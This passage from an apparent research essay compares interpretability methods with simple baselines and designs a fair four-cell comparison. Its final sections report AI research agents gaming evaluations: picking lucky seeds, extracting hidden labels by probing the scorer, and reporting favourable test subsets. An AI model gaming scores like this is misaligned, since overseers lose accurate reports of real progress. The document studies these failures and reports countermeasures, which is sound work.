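$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

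If the examples and the explanation already determine the answer, the mutual information $I$ is zero and no tool can help. If the tool supplies 0.02 nats of further information, it can add at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points. This formalizes the earlier point about visible evidence.

The simplest internal method in the study is a gradient. It measures how much a small change to the input would shift the model's decision:

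$$g_j = \sum_{t\in j}\left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t}\right\rVert$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", and $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ at the input. The sum covers the tokens that state fact $j$. If the rule depends on a car's horsepower but not its colour, $g_j$ should be larger for horsepower than for colour. RelP (relevance patching) is a more refined way to assign scores like $g_j$. Circuit tracing is much more elaborate and follows the answer back through a network of SAE-like features.

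These are the percentages of answers that the agent predicted correctly, averaged over 240 models in each column:

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation training | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
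| SAE features ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were correct, reading them worked best. When they were absent or false, gradients and RelP added about 3 to 5 points of accuracy, while SAE features and circuit tracing did not reliably help. These gains are modest because the agent also has to work out exact thresholds from ten examples. RelP helped more with identifying which facts the rule uses, raising the F1 score from 61.6% to 78.4% in the setting without explanation training.

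The gradient and SAE methods both had full access to the same models, and both used gradients. Giving the agent the gradient by itself improved the predictions, but giving it labelled SAE features ranked by gradient did not. The extra processing had removed the useful part of the signal, or at least hidden it from the agent.

Zhong and colleagues then checked what each tool's scores depend on. After accounting for which fact was being scored and its value, whether the fact belongs to the rule explained a further 56% of the variation in scores for RelP, 19% for the plain gradient, 2% for the logit lens and 0.1% for the SAE features ranked by gradient. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens's scores came from which fact was being scored. This resembles the problem in CHIVE, where the tools described what was present without showing what drove the behaviour. CHIVE didn't test gradients,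 so we don't know whether they would have helped there.

Elaborate methods sometimes help. RelP did better than the plain gradient in all three columns, and in AuditBench the activation oracle was more useful than the much simpler logit lens. But more effort did not fix the SAE's poor results in Pando. A Claude agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor, including some with SAE features. Its best version combined RelP with better prompts and checks, and was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP.

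Fine-tuning damage may also have distorted some of these comparisons. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models with DPO, using the same hidden rules, because the originals had become worse at ordinary conversation. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models with planted quirks, its success correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. These correlations don't prove that damage caused the logit lens's poor results in Pando, but it may have contributed.

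## What each explanation predicts about future comparisons

Few of the tests so far can distinguish between the explanations, because most changed several things at once. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, replaced both the features and the concepts when they repeated AxBench. A better test starts from predictions that could turn out wrong. The last row of the table is a variant of the benchmark explanation, in which prompting wins because it uses the ability that developers trained into the model.

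| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it | Partial test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal tuning | Gaps close under equal budgets, on every kind of task | A clear gap after equal searches | ReFT-r1 still steered six times as well as the linear probe after equal searches |
| Benchmarks | Gaps close or reverse only on discovery tasks, at any budget | Elaborate methods still lose when nobody has named the concept | An SAE pipeline tied with a plain one at comparing two models |
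| Incentives | Results depend on who ran the comparison and whether they registered it in advance, and critics' margins shrink too | Neutral, registered comparisons reproduce the published margins | New bioinformatics methods won 95% of their inventors' comparisons and 64% of neutral ones |
| Real limits | Gaps survive all of these changes, and better reconstruction of activations does not help | Better reconstruction brings better task scores, or the gap disappears on discovery tasks | Newer SAE designs were hardly better at probing |
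| Borrowed ability | Prompting's lead grows with model size, while a linear probe's need not | Prompting's lead stays flat as models grow | Prompting's steering score was half as high again on the larger Gemma model |

The prediction about reconstruction matters because SAE researchers have used reconstruction error to measure progress. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team looks back on designs that lowered this error and admits that it didn't know how low the error had to be or how to infer from it what SAEs can do.

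### Where the predictions coincide

The benchmark and limits explanations both predict that the elaborate method will still lose on a labelled task with equal budgets. Most of the careful comparisons, including Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study, are of this kind, so running more of them won't show which explanation is right. Their predictions differ only for discovery tasks.

Tuning and incentives are also easy to confuse, because both predict that an inventor's margin over the baseline will shrink when someone else repeats the comparison. A neutral team will probably tune the baseline better, and it has no reason to hold back a disappointing result. To separate the two explanations, the team can deliberately tune the baseline less. If the margin returns, uneven tuning can produce it without selective publication.

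Borrowed ability and real limits both predict that prompting will beat an SAE, so a second baseline, an ordinary probe compared with an SAE probe, helps distinguish them. If prompting wins through borrowed ability, its lead should grow as models get better at following instructions, but the ordinary probe's lead has no reason to grow too. If the SAE itself is limited, it should do worse than both baselines at every model size. Model size is only a rough measure of the ability to follow instructions, so testing the same model before and after its instruction training would be more direct.

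### An experiment with four cells

The experiment has four cells, which combine equal or unequal tuning budgets with labelled or discovery tasks. In each cell, a neutral team measures the baseline's lead, which is the baseline's score minus the elaborate method's. With unequal budgets, the team tunes the baseline but runs the elaborate method as downloaded, which is what defenders of SAEs accuse critics of doing. A paper by a method's inventor usually has the opposite imbalance, which would reverse the sign of the tuning effect. The team gives both methods the concept's name and examples of it in the labelled tasks, and withholds them in the discovery tasks. Before the first run, the team registers the tasks, the budgets and the rule for choosing each method's best configuration.

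The leads below are invented, in percentage points. The first three rows show what each explanation would produce by itself.

| | Unequal, labelled | Equal, labelled | Unequal, discovery | Equal, discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning alone | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Benchmarks alone | 10 | 10 | 0 or less | 0 or less |
| Limits alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A mixture | 10 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Let $L_{UL}$ be the lead with unequal budgets on the labelled task, $L_{ED}$ the lead with equal budgets on the discovery task, and so on. The two effects are

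$$\text{tuning} = \frac{(L_{UL}-L_{EL})+(L_{UD}-L_{ED})}{2}, \qquad \text{task} = \frac{(L_{UL}-L_{UD})+(L_{EL}-L_{ED})}{2}$$

In the mixture, equal tuning reduces the baseline's lead by 6 points on both kinds of task, and moving to a discovery task reduces it by 5 points at both tuning budgets. The residual is the lead in the last cell, −1, which means the elaborate method is ahead there by 1 point. The three numbers add up to the lead in the first cell (6 + 5 − 1 = 10). A critic who ran only that cell would report a 10-point win for the baseline.

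Leads of 10, 9, 9 and 8 would give that critic the same headline result, but tuning and the type of task would account for only one point each. The residual of +8 would suggest that the SAEs have real limits. It wouldn't prove this, because the text in the discovery task might still give the answer away, as the transcripts did in Karvonen and colleagues' study. The team could follow up by swapping in SAEs with better reconstruction. If the limits are real, the residual should barely change.

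Real results are unlikely to be this tidy. Suppose equal tuning cuts the lead from 10 points to 4 on the labelled task and from 2 to −1 on the discovery task. The formulas then attribute 4.5 points to tuning and 6.5 to the task. These add up to the correct total of 11, but only because the formulas split the overlap evenly. Another split would be just as defensible, so the team should publish all four leads.

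One neutral team runs all four cells, so comparing them can't measure the effect of incentives. To measure it, the team could give the same protocol to a group that invented the elaborate method and to a group that has criticised it. If incentives matter, the critics should report a larger lead for the baseline than the neutral team does, and the inventors should report a smaller one. Both differences should shrink when the groups register their plans.

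### How many runs it takes

Two runs of the same method rarely get the same score. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured this variation in coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs by themselves. They had six pairings of an agent and a model improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each pairing 52 times. The typical spread between runs of one pairing was larger than the range of the six averages. With three runs each, the weaker of two pairings that used the same model would have scored higher 28 to 44% of the time.

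They estimate the number of runs needed per method as

$$n = \frac{16\,s^2}{g^2}$$

where $g$ is the gap to detect and $s$ the standard deviation between runs. This gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. The difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$, and the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 to do so 80% of the time. Solving for $n$ gives $2 \times 2.8^2$, or about 16, times $s^2/g^2$.

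Suppose the scores in the invented experiment have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the team wants to detect a gap of 3. It needs 16 × 16 / 9, or about 28 runs per arm. Two methods in each of four cells make eight arms, or 224 runs in total. Each lead then has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The residual of −1 would count as a tie, while a residual of +8 would be more than seven standard errors from zero.

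The tuning and task effects each average over all four cells, so they have the same standard error as a single lead. Finding out whether tuning matters 3 points more on one kind of task than on the other takes four times as many runs, about 114 per arm.

Each run has to repeat the whole procedure of searching for settings within the budget, choosing the best on validation data, and scoring that choice on fresh test data. Searching once and repeating only the winning configuration would not show how much the result depended on luck in the search. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly judges a tuned system by the average result of its tuning procedure when comparing it with a default one.

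More runs can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same flight-delay programs on data from a later year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement. The neutral team should therefore spread its runs over many concepts and test both methods on the same ones, so that differences in difficulty between concepts largely cancel.

### Making the budgets equal

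Methods given the same number of trials can use very different amounts of compute. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which tests ways for agents to improve their own code, reports its coding results both after 40 rounds of revision and at a shared budget of about 146 million tokens. Its method led in both comparisons, which is more convincing than either result alone.

Some methods don't use their full budget. In *AGL-SKILL* (2026), coding agents had up to $25 to improve another agent, and a quarter of them stopped with more than a fifth of it unspent. Larger budgets didn't reliably improve scores.

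The budget can also determine how large a lead looks. One search strategy in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) scored 1.603 after 250 rounds, on a scale where the reference method scores 1, but only 1.191 after 2,000 rounds. That scale rewards fast early progress, and the ordering reversed when the comparison used the quality of the final solution. The neutral team should therefore measure the lead at several budgets, as Dodge and colleagues advise.

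Human insight, such as the idea for the attention-based probe, is harder to equalise than trials or compute. One solution is to have the same AI agent work on both methods, with the same instructions and hours. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave four agents 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve the best published model on scientific benchmarks. At least one agent succeeded on each of the 20 benchmarks, almost entirely through ordinary engineering such as changing learning rates or enlarging the network. On a benchmark for finding cones in images of Mars, replacing the object detector with an older standard design raised average precision from 16.5 to 30.4. The published models evidently had a lot of room for tuning. An agent can still draw on more tricks for a common method than for a new one, so equal hours wouldn't give quite equal insight.

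### Scoring a discovery

When nobody knows what there is to discover, researchers have no known answer to score a method against. They can plant a behaviour through narrow fine-tuning and test which methods find it, but the fine-tuning leaves traces that make the search unrealistically easy. They can ask a judge model how interesting a hypothesis is, but an interesting hypothesis may be false. They can also derive a prediction from the hypothesis and test it, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their prompt edits.

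Prediction looks like the best choice here, because methods in all four cells can be scored on how well their output predicts what the model will do on new prompts. Some discoveries would get no credit, such as a correct account of what a model believed that changes no prediction. The baseline also has to change with the task. A linear probe needs labels, so the baseline in the discovery cells would probably be a language model that reads transcripts. The task effect therefore includes both the change of baseline and the loss of labels.

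### The objection to proxy tasks

All four cells use proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for what researchers ultimately want, such as evidence that a future model is honest. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends proxy tasks but also gives an example of how they can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits it is about to lie would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on the proxy without serving the goal. Some critics reply that this leaves open the hardest part, which is how anyone would notice when this has happened.

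Testing on data that nobody has optimised on can reveal overfitting. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports an experiment in which a coding agent looked for ways to estimate a model's score on 107 computer tasks from 32 of them. Its 34 candidate methods cut the error on the six models it could check from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the researchers had withheld, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The four-cell experiment similarly needs a set of concepts that neither side sees during tuning. But this would only catch overfitting to particular examples. It would not help if every concept in the experiment were a poor stand-in for deception, because the withheld concepts would have the same flaw.

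Other critics think interpretability shouldn't be part of these comparisons at all. Its researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, and a proxy task then scores them against people who don't. These critics predict that the research that survives will be whatever improved the score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works, and this is a real risk.

But understanding can be tested too. Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve", and want prompting and fine-tuning among the baselines. They also want researchers to test explanations by intervening on the model, as causal methods do, and to check that unrelated behaviour stays the same. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a similar distinction, calling baselines crucial for work that offers a new method but saying that work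 that offers understanding should mainly provide nontrivial predictions that turn out right.

One commenter on the post rejected planning research around its expected use, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance where their work would lead. Google DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. The team suggests stopping after about two weeks to check whether a line of work is leading anywhere. The commenter may be right about how to choose projects, but the argument is much weaker once a method exists and its inventors recommend it for a particular job, because trying a prompt on the same job then takes little effort.

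### When beating a baseline is the reward

AI agents have begun to do alignment research themselves, and some of them work towards a score with a baseline built into it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents tried to maximise the "performance gap recovered",

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

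where the three accuracies belong to the newly trained student, the weak model, and the same student trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 agent-hours between them. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh as much.

The agents also had unlimited access to the scoring system, so the test set became a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others recovered hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. The best idea carried over to new maths and coding datasets, so the gain was not all luck. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the top ideas in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was half a point, within the noise.

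Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a lower baseline, the untrained model. Their agents trained small models to avoid ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, and the leading method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten. The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but each researcher had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 methods. If all 150 had been equally good and differed only by noise, the best would still have scored about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and researchers.

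The agents mostly used familiar techniques. For power-seeking, 95% of the methods relied on preference optimisation, usually DPO. Methods became more complex and scored higher as a run progressed, but among methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. Research agents with simple designs also do well. In *FML-bench* (2026), an agent that simply kept improving its best solution so far nearly matched the best agent with a more elaborate search.

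*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline. Agents try to improve the training algorithm in a research repository, and the original algorithm gets the same hardware, time limit and evaluator as the agent's version. Of 290 attempts, 124 did worse than the original. On a scale where the original scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1, attempts that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, and those that changed only things like hyperparameters and model size averaged 0.126. Better settings alone could therefore have given the original algorithm some of the gain. Because this baseline runs as its developers left it, a stricter reward would first let an agent tune the original algorithm for the same number of hours and count only the improvement beyond that.

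Without such a rule, agents will tend to find the same flattering comparisons that people do, and they can try far more of them. In Zhong and colleagues' pilot study for *Automating ML for Science*, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on a favourable part of the test set. After the researchers hid the test data and gave scoring and auditing to separate agents, the auditors found no gaming. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, 26 of which re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Even a low rate of cheating can distort a comparison when only the best result counts. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, only 10 of the 312 runs broke the data rules, but those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs.

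Hiding the final score from agents seems to make them less likely to raise their visible score without a matching real improvement. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system rewrite its own research agent and kept only the versions that did better on hidden data. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of such false improvements fell from 55% to 32%.

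Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect alignment research to be especially vulnerable because nobody can safely release a powerful model to see whether it misbehaves, so every reward has to rely on a proxy. They add that optimising research for human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. An unfairly weak baseline could easily be such an error, since reviewers apparently missed the software bug that Limozin and colleagues traced.

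The same agents could also make fair comparisons much cheaper. Chen and colleagues' agents had to write a short paper on each method before seeing any results, and the system then froze the text, so every experiment was preregistered. Wen and colleagues point out that agents record their failures by default, so far fewer negative results would go unpublished. Their agents cost about $22 an hour, including compute. If each of the 224 runs in the four-cell experiment took six hours, the experiment would cost about $30,000.
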